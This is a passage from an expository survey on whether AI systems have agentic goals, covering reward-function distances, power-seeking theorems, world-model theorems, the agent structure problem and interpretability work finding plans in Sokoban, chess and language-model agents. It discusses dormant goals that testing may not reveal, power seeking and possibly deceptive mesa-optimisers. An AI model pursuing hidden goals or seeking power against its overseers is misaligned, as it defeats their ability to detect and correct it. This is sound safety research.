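Dividing the result by its size removes any difference in scale. Kapelko's score is then the distance between the standardised versions of the goal and the ideal agent's goal.

This formula includes the transition function $\tau$, so the distance between two goals can depend on the environment, even though, according to the notes, the standard form allows us to "ignore the environment dynamics". In the icy floor example, suppose $\pi$ chooses between the two actions at random, so that the standard form subtracts the average of their expected rewards. On ice, goals A and B both become 0.075 for stepping and −0.075 for staying, and the distance between them is zero. On the dry floor, goal A becomes 0.2 and −0.2, while goal B becomes −0.3 and 0.3. After each is divided by its size, they point in exactly opposite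 directions, and their distance is 2, the largest possible with the usual straight-line measure.

Skalse and colleagues say plainly that STARC distances depend on the transition function. They don't consider this much of a limitation, because a developer can estimate the distance from samples without knowing $\tau$, and can use the environment where the system will eventually work instead of the one where it trained. The dependence also has a benefit. Suppose that $R_2$ considers policy $\pi_2$ at least as good as $\pi_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can cost only a limited amount according to $R_1$:

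$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2)$$

$U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions, and $d$ is the distance between them. A matching theorem guarantees that a large distance also means a large possible loss. EPIC, which leaves out the transition function, has neither guarantee. It also requires someone to choose a distribution of states and actions, so it still depends on an assumption about the world.

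Experiments support the theorems. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The reward lost by optimising the wrong function had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC.

STARC distances computed in the training environment can't reveal a dormant goal. Suppose one reward function only penalises moving, and another also gives a reward of 10 for standing on a lever. No state in training contains a lever, and Skalse and colleagues remove states that a system can't reach, so the distance between the two functions is zero in the training environment. Both are then equally far from Kapelko's ideal agent. Skalse and colleagues criticise another measure, DARD, because rewards for impossible transitions can affect it. That sensitivity is a flaw for their purpose, which is to predict how a reward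 function will perform in a known environment. But a developer looking for dormant goals needs to know about rewards for things that were impossible in training.

Kapelko's use of STARC adds two assumptions. The paper treats two reward functions as close if they lead to the same optimal behaviour, but STARC compares how they rank all policies. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0 under one reward function, and 1, 0 and 0.9 under another. The best action is the same, but the STARC distance is 1.63 out of a possible 2. The paper also assumes that some reward function corresponds to the ideal agent. Curiosity depends on the system's current predictions, which change as it learns. An ordinary reward function can't depend on these predictions unless the state includes the system's beliefs.

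Estimating the distance in a large environment would be difficult even with these problems solved. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm. Goals that differed only by potential shaping should have had a distance of zero, but the estimate was 0.90, and for exactly opposite goals it was 1.71 instead of 2. They attribute the inflated estimates to noise, which always adds to the total, and point out that the ranking was still correct. A developer could therefore compare several goals, but could learn little from a single score of 0.9 about whether a goal was agentic.

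### Does training favour agentic goals?

Kapelko argues that the ideal function is smooth and convex, and that training is therefore likely to produce agents spontaneously. In a convex function, any local minimum is also a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse one. But the paper discusses only smoothness and later refers to convexity as something it has shown. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, but not necessarily in the weights of a neural network, which training adjusts.

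The argument for smoothness also has a gap. Empowerment involves a maximum, and the maximum of smooth functions can have a corner. For example, the larger of $x$ and $-x$ changes direction abruptly at zero. Kapelko relies on results about "maximal functions", but these results don't cover this case. Despite the name, maximal functions are built from averages over regions around each point.

The paper also estimates how closely a network could match the ideal function. It takes a lower limit on the number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$, and treats it as an equation. For a network with 20 layers and $10^{10}$ parameters, this gives

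$$\varepsilon^{-1/36}=10^{10}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\varepsilon=10^{-360}$$

A lower limit on the size a network needs doesn't show that a network of that size would suffice, let alone that training would find the right weights.

Kapelko then calculates what share of all functions are agentic. If a function has $n$ possible inputs and values between 0 and $M$, the share within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal is about $(2\varepsilon/M)^n$. With $2\varepsilon/M=0.01$ and ten inputs, that is $10^{-20}$. The share is the same for functions close to any other function, including one that rewards doing nothing, so the calculation doesn't show that agency is especially rare. Kapelko partly recognises this, attributing the small number to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

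Finally, the paper cites a fast rate of convergence for convex problems whose solutions are mostly zeros. It doesn't compare agentic goals with others under the same conditions, and it reports no experiment. These calculations give little reason to believe that agency is likely to emerge in training, though the claim may be true.

### Goals that make power useful

A separate line of research derives the pursuit of power from the environment instead of putting it into the goal. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far several such theorems, including this one, bear on the risk that AI poses to humanity.

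For example, a system might have to choose between two corridors. The left one leads to a single room, and the right one leads to a hall with doors to three more rooms. The system will stay in whichever room it enters, and each room has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the rooms, each representing a different goal, and in 18 of them the best room is on the right. The hall is therefore the better choice for three quarters of the goals, even though none of them rewards reaching the hall or having more options.

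Turner and colleagues measure power, roughly, by how well a system could do on average across many goals. An interview with Turner on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, explains the related notion of a Q-value, which is how well a system can achieve its goal after taking a given action in a given state. If the rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms gives 0.75 on average and a single room gives 0.5. Empowerment gives the same order, with $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, in the hall and 0 in the left corridor.

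Both measures change if someone locks two of the doors in the hall. Each corridor then leads to one room, and only half of the goals favour the right corridor. Most goals favoured the hall before because it led to more rooms and because all 24 assignments were counted as equally plausible. Training may produce some goals more often than others, so the share of trained systems that seek power could be higher or lower than the share of goals that favour the hall.

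The result also depends on goals being about places. Suppose instead that a goal assigns a reward to each of the 390,625 possible sequences of eight actions on the lever grid, regardless of where they lead. Each of the five first actions begins 78,125 of those sequences, so if the rewards are random, every first action is equally likely to be the best, whatever the grid looks like.

With this approach, developers don't need to know the system's goal. If a lever opened three locked rooms, reaching it could help a capable system achieve many different goals, and a tester could see that from the plan of the building. Reaching a lever that did nothing would serve only a goal specifically about levers, which these theorems would not help the tester anticipate.

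### What can be said about a goal on its own

Some properties of a goal can be defined without a transition function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that produced it. "Be on the lever" is consequentialist, while "press up eight times" is not. Anyone can check this from the reward function and a list of possible outcomes, without knowing which actions lead to which outcomes.

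When rewards arrive step by step, definitions based on even such simple properties have to allow for potential shaping. For example, Xu and Rivera suggest that agentic goals tend to have sparse rewards. A reward function that is nonzero only at the lever is sparse. But if the potential of each cell is minus its distance from the lever, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, shaping adds $0.9\times(-2)+3=1.2$ to the reward for moving from three cells away to two, and most other steps also get a nonzero reward. The reward function is no longer sparse, although it expresses the same goal. A definition based on sparsity would therefore have to depend on whether any equivalent reward function is sparse.

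The mentor's list suggests judging a goal by how much planning it requires, but this also depends on the world. Reaching a lever takes no planning if it is in the next cell and a lot if it is at the far end of a maze. The notebook instead treats planning as a capacity that an agent may or may not have. It gives the example of a bacterium that swims towards food by sensing whether the concentration is rising, without any model of itself or of how its movements will affect its position. It also notes that a system can value distant rewards highly and still head straight for the nearest marker, ignoring any obstacles. That describes the reflex policy fairly well, but it is a fact about the policy rather than the goal.

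A more promising definition would adapt Kenton and colleagues' test to goals, and call a goal agentic if the best policy for it changes when actions have different effects. "Be on the lever" would then be agentic, but "press up eight times" would not, because its best policy is the same in every world. Since this definition doesn't depend on any particular environment, a dormant goal would qualify even if training never gave the system a chance to pursue it. A problem is that "be in the starting corner" also qualifies. The best policy for it on an ordinary grid is to do nothing, but on a grid with a conveyor belt the system would have to keep walking against the belt.

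A developer can therefore tell without a transition function whether a goal concerns outcomes, and sometimes whether two reward functions express the same goal. How much agency a goal requires depends on which worlds are considered and how they are weighted. Seeking a lever requires more agency than staying in a corner only if grids with distant levers are given more weight than grids with conveyor belts, and neither reward function determines those weights.

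## What must a system contain if it succeeds in many environments?

If success in enough environments required a particular internal structure, agency would be a fact about the system, and observers wouldn't have to agree on how to weight environments or goals. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 was an early attempt to prove something like this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem shows only that the best regulator has a deterministic policy, and a policy that takes the same action in every state would qualify. This is much weaker than the common summary of the theorem, "every good controller of a system must have a model of it". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proves a stronger version, in which the best regulator is equivalent to one that reconstructs the state of the world and then acts on it, though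 the regulator may not carry out this reconstruction internally.

Two more recent theorems start instead from how well a system performs. One concerns systems that cope with many changes to their environment, and the other concerns systems that achieve many goals in a single environment.

### Recovering a causal model from flipped decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of distribution shifts. Such a model predicts the effects of interventions as well as the probability of each event.

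In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility $U$ that depends on the decision and on other variables. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by following its policy $\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The theorem requires the agent to have low regret after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that depends on no other variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions. The proof varies the mixture to find the point where the agent's decision changes.

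The awning controller can illustrate this. Suppose that it now has to decide before it can see the weather. The rewards are the same as before: 1 for an open awning in the rain, −1 for one in dry weather, and 0 for a closed one. The natural probability of rain is $p$, which the tester doesn't know. The tester tells the controller that a machine will now cause rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. Opening the awning then earns, on average,

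$$q+(1-q)(2p-1)$$

If $p$ is 0.3, this expression is −0.4 when $q$ is zero and rises to zero when $q$ reaches 2/7, where an ideal controller starts opening the awning. The tester sees the decision change at that value of $q$, sets the expression to zero and solves for $p$, which gives $p=(1-2q)/(2-2q)=0.3$ without observing the weather.

The tester can use the same method to learn which variables affect which others. Suppose the tester also forces the wind to blow from the west, and the flip moves to $q=1/6$. The probability of rain must now be 0.4, so the wind affects the rain. If forcing a barometer to read "low" leaves the flip at 2/7, the barometer doesn't affect the rain, even if low readings usually accompany it. With enough interventions, the tester can recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

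An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. A controller with a regret of up to 0.07 might flip anywhere from about $q=0.24$ to $q=0.34$, so the tester learns only that $p$ is between about 0.25 and 0.35. Halving the regret roughly halves this range. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, although a tester may miss weak causal links. They tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, and compared its errors at different levels of regret with those of random guessing.

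The result adds to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, because a system that changes its policy correctly after every intervention must also have information about what those interventions do. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To assess their risks without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

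For the theorem to hold, the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and at least one shift must change which policy is best. The decision also can't affect the other variables that determine the utility. That excludes the lever grid, where each move changes the system's position. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have such effects. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies without changing its average.

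### Recovering a world model from bets

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, such as "reach state A, take action 1 there, and arrive in state B at the next step". A goal can have several steps and include alternatives joined by "or". Its depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ for goals up to depth $n$ if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest that any policy could achieve.

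Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any $n$ above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

On the icy floor, a mouse that steps right lands on the right with probability 0.75. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error in the estimate of this probability is at most 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.020 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible, the error is at most 0.061 at depth 1,001. Competence at long tasks therefore requires accurate information about the environment, even if the agent usually fails.

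To find $P$, the tester offers the agent a choice of two bets. The agent wins the first if it lands on the right at most $r$ times in ten attempts, and the second if it lands there more than $r$ times. Each bet requires a different first action, so the tester can tell which one the agent chose without watching the attempts.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ landings | Chance of more than $r$ landings | Better bet |
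|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | at most 8 |

An ideal agent switches bets at $r=8$. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from 8 and divides by the 10 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.75. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 might switch at $r=7$, where the two bets are almost equally good, and the estimate would then be 0.65. More attempts make the estimate more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

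Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
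| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with the agents that had trained for longer. There are 100 pairs of states and actions, so an agent trained for 500 steps tries each pair only five times on average, and no choice of bets can reveal what an agent hasn't learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts for its worst case.

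The agents in this experiment already had explicit world models and used them to plan, although the extraction procedure had access only to their policies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure works, but only the theorem supports the claim that a network trained without a world model will learn one.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem also allows agents to be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true value.

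More importantly, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses one to plan. A tester can work out the transition probabilities from the system's bets, but the system may have no component that represents them.

Achieving many goals also requires less knowledge than coping with many changes to the environment. Suppose each state consists of a temperature and a pressure. The transition function gives the probability of every combination that could follow each action, which is enough to plan for any goal. But the function may not show whether temperature affects pressure or the reverse. An agent needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them.

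### Weaker assumptions

Several results from 2026 relax the assumptions of the goal-based theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomize their actions, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets always does at least half as well as possible, yet its choices reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

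Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. The goals still refer to the actual states, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Strangely, this means that after choosing its bet, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, and can succeed without knowing that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead show that an agent that is optimal for enough goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. They assume that a tester can reset the environment and repeat a test.

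*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets, one that succeeds with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. If it does 15% worse than the best possible, it must be choosing the worse bet 20% of the time, so its choices reveal which outcome it treats as more likely even if its policy is randomized. When an agent can't see the whole state, the same reasoning shows that its memory must distinguish between histories that call for different bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that aren't told their task. Their memory must therefore contain any information they have about the world.

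A system that is good at achieving one goal can lack most of the information about its environment that it would need for other goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an observer who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from finding out which policy is best for a given reward function. If the environment has $n$ states and $m$ actions, the observer gains exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits, for any reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant. For 25 states and five actions, this is about 58 bits. A full list of where each action leads from each cell of a 25-cell grid takes about 580 bits, because each of the 125 entries could name any of 25 cells.

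### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

A world model is only part of what most people mean by an agent. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on a version of this question, now known as the agent structure problem. The short introduction *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system behaving like an agent probably has the structure of one.

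In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair proposes that this structure has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of the system's values that selects among those results. Altair then imagines running every policy in a wide class of environments and keeping those that perform well. Let $t$ be how long they run, $\delta$ how far their performance falls short of the ideal, and $n$ the greatest length allowed for a policy's description. The hope is to find a function $\epsilon$ such that every remaining policy satisfies

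$$\mathrm{struct}(\pi)\ge 1-\epsilon(t,\delta,n)$$

Here $\mathrm{struct}(\pi)$ is the policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 to 1. Ideally, $\epsilon$ would approach zero as policies ran longer and came closer to ideal performance. Altair says this isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "struct" or the measure of performance. Altair would be as excited by a disproof as by a proof.

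The standard test case is the lookup table. It has no world model, planner or values, but it can copy any policy with a finite number of possible histories, so good behaviour alone can't imply agent structure. The limit on length is meant to exclude tables. With the start and the lever in their corners, a table for the seeking policy needs a row for each layout of walls, and the number of layouts grows very quickly with the size of the grid.

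| Grid | Cells that may hold a wall | Layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 23 | 8,388,608 |
| 6×6 | 34 | about 17 billion |
| 10×10 | 98 | about $3\times10^{29}$ |

A program that searches for a shortest path might take a few hundred bytes and would work on all three grids. If the start and the lever could be in any two cells of the 5×5 grid, the table would need 600 times as many rows, or about 5 billion, while the program would not need to be much longer. Altair suggests enlarging the class of environments as another way to exclude tables, because any finite table will fail if the class is large enough.

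A trained network's size sets the limit on length. The 5×5 table takes up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per layout, which is enough to store a path of eight moves. A network with a billion parameters of two bytes each could hold more than a hundred such tables. The argument from length therefore can't show that a large network searches for its paths on the 5×5 grid, though it would rule out a complete table for the 10×10 grid.

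Short programs don't have to search either. Altair gives the example of a system that can solve any maze without loops by keeping to the left-hand wall. The same rule works on the lever grid. Both corners are on the outer edge, so a system that keeps its left hand on the edge or on the walls joined to it will reach the lever whenever a path exists. It takes eight moves with the walls in column 2, the same as the seeking policy, and 16 with the walls in row 2. This rule is far shorter than any table and has no representation of the lever. To exclude it, a tester would have to require shortest paths or move the lever, for example to the middle of an open grid, where the system would go round the edge forever.

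Garrabrant's question allows another answer to the lookup table, that the agent-like structure is in the process that produced it. To fill in 8.4 million shortest paths, someone would probably run a search program 8.4 million times. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat similarly, as inheriting its agency from its designers. The structure may well be there, but this answer makes the conjecture less useful for safety, because a developer has to decide whether to release the table, not the program that produced it.

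The world-model theorems also apply to lookup tables, so they don't settle the problem. If a table stored the best bet for every goal, the procedure of Richens and colleagues would extract the same transition probabilities from it as from a planner. The theorems show that the policy contains the information in a world model, which is a weak form of the first part of Altair's structure, but not that the system has a planner or represents its values.

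### The environments where the seeking policy succeeds

On the lever grid, staying put is best in training whatever the moves do, so the idle, reflex and seeking policies all have zero regret. A system can therefore behave perfectly in training without any information about how its moves work, so its success doesn't show what it contains. Richens and Everitt assume that some shift changes the best policy, but without a lever, no rearrangement of the walls does. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that a system must make distinctions that its goals never test.

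The seeking policy succeeds on grids with a lever, and its routes depend on the walls in the right way, so it must contain information about which moves lead where. The goal-based theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because it pursues one goal and a tester can't give it others. It also isn't robust in the sense that Richens and Everitt require, because it fails once an engineer swaps "left" and "right". To establish even this much success, someone would already have had to watch the policy go to the lever.

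Developers can learn more from the theorems about systems that train on many varied tasks. If such a system achieves many long-term goals, its policy must encode an accurate world model. Richens and Everitt prove that a good causal model is enough to find good policies for any other utility function over the same variables, so a system with a dormant goal might be able to pursue it competently at the first opportunity, without practice. *Behavior versus structure* argues that this is why structure matters, since agent-like structure generalises to other inputs, while agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not.

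However, a world model isn't evidence of a dormant goal. Two networks could contain the same model of the grid even if one had the idle policy and the other had the seeking policy. A developer who found that model in both would know that both had the information needed to plan a route to the lever, but not which one would go there.

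## Can goals and plans be found inside a trained network?

To tell the seeking policy from the idle one before a lever appears, a developer would have to find the goal inside the network. A mechanistic test, which examines a system's internal computation, might find it, but the tester first needs an account of what counts as a goal in that computation.

Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known account, in which an optimiser searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Suppose the options are actions $a$ from a set $A$, $m(a)$ is the outcome the system predicts for $a$, and $U$ is the objective. The system then computes something like

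$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}U(m(a))$$

and a tester would look inside the network for the options, the predictions and the scores.

The main reason to prefer an internal account is that a system can pursue a goal badly. A chess player who loses every game may be trying as hard as the winners, and an observer who sees only the moves has to infer both the player's goal and skill. Someone who could see the player comparing moves by how likely they were to lead to checkmate would know the goal despite the losses.

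### Goals without search and search without goals

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski objects that their definition covers only one of two different things called optimisation. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. A control process has only one path through the world and must act well at every step. A thermostat is a controller. It follows a rule such as "turn the heater on below 20°" and doesn't compare what would happen with and without heating.

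Even impressive systems can work without comparing alternatives. Demski points out that plants achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A heat-seeking missile might keep a simple model of where its target is and still steer by a fixed formula. A chess program, however, compares alternatives, because the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes only the chess program, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they contain a search.

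Controllers can also be dangerous. Demski associates carefully planned deception with systems that search, but allows that a controller could be severely misaligned without searching. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the network that collected more keys than it needed may have had only a rule for heading to the nearest key. A system following the left-hand rule would also reach the lever without searching.

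A system can also search without having a goal about the world. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, a 2021 forum post, distinguishes optimising over things in a model from optimising over things in the world. Google Maps' route-finder searches a map for the fastest route, so it seems to meet Hubinger and colleagues' criterion, but it does nothing to make anyone take that route. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent objective that worries them.

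The other half of the criterion, a represented objective, is no easier to define. People pursue goals, though presumably no part of the human brain stores a score for every possible outcome. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests thinking of goals as goal-models, which are like world models except that they represent how an agent wants the world to be. A tester might then look for a represented scene, such as the system standing on the lever, instead of a score for that scene. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

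### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Researchers have had more success finding plans. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as the system's later moves, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

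According to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The paper studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in world model or planner. It processed the board three times before each move and carried information over from one move to the next.

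One set of probes predicted whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the activations for that square, so it could hardly have computed the route itself. Probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if it was still improving its plan.

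For the intervention, they built 400 levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice of route was the player's own path, and in the other half it was the path of a box. Training a probe produces a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, such as "right" or "never". Adding this vector to the activations $g_{x,y}$ for a square,

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing that answer there. Bush and colleagues added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with adding vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

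| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Altering the internal plan changed the behaviour, usually in the intended way. Vectors from untrained probes also worked surprisingly often, although their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the short route. Such disturbance can't explain most of the results in the third layer.

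Looking inside a network can also explain behaviour that seems pointless from outside. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicted a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute. An observer who compared its moves with the shortest solution would have counted the pacing as mistakes.

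In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the planning method from that network's weights, the parameters learned in training. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store planned moves. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another can form. When two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

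Wiping what those 59 planning channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers could also make the player take a different action in 53.2% of cases by changing the channels for the player's movement, but in only 20.7% by using a probe for that movement. They explain that probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well but be partly wrong about where the network represents its plan.

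Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude that a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent now exists. The network they studied clearly searches, and it has channels that mark the targets, but its objective is harder to locate. During training it lost 0.1 points for each step it took, yet the values in its planning channels don't record path length. The network generally takes the shorter path because it is the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. A tester looking for a stored preference for short paths would find none, even though the network usually behaves as if it had one.

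### Chess moves that a network finds and rejects

In earlier work on chess, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that a network looks ahead along a single line of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* describes their study of the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They mainly used activation patching, which means running the network on two versions of an input and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying activations for the squares where later moves in the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. A probe could also predict the player's move after next. The study didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is closer to what most people mean by search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural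 networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

But a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to each earlier layer to see which move each would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described still worked in these puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In 97.0% of the puzzles, a separate output that estimates the chance of winning gave a higher value after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

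Sandmann and colleagues suspected that later layers favoured safe play. When they changed the activations to counteract this, the network found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a planner in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do, because other parts may override the plan. If a developer finds a harmful plan that never affects the output, whatever overrides it in training might not do so in an unfamiliar situation.

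### A language model looking for a square

Raghu Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026). They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model OpenAI released in 2025. Each prompt contained a text grid and an instruction to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned in writing before choosing each move.

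The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten grids of each combination and ran the model ten times on each. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

They then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's success rate or the accuracy of its moves. A model that headed for one corner, as Langosco and colleagues' maze network did, would have done badly on many of the altered grids. When the researchers hid distant cells, the model backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends, as did the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. The researchers left this setting for later work because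 they couldn't tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness.

When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. In a grid with a key but no door, it still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The attraction was weak overall, since only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed through a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key.

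Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its attraction to keys resembles a dormant goal, because the prompt didn't ask for keys and tests on grids without keys would not have revealed it. But a learned association could produce the same moves without any goal of collecting keys.

The internal tests used probes trained to classify each grid cell as containing the model, the goal, a wall or open floor, based on activations from the last few tokens before the model began to reason. Probes with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11×11 grids they reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for linear probes. The recovered maps often missed walls, but the most likely positions for the model and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps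 because its activations then related more to the next move than to the whole grid.

The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the recovered map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, which they take as evidence that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid. That is plausible, but the real grid explained more of the moves overall, about 87% against 82.5% for the map. The map's figure rose above the real grid's when the researchers considered several possible positions for the model and the goal, but some increase was to be expected because more positions give a move more ways to count as right.

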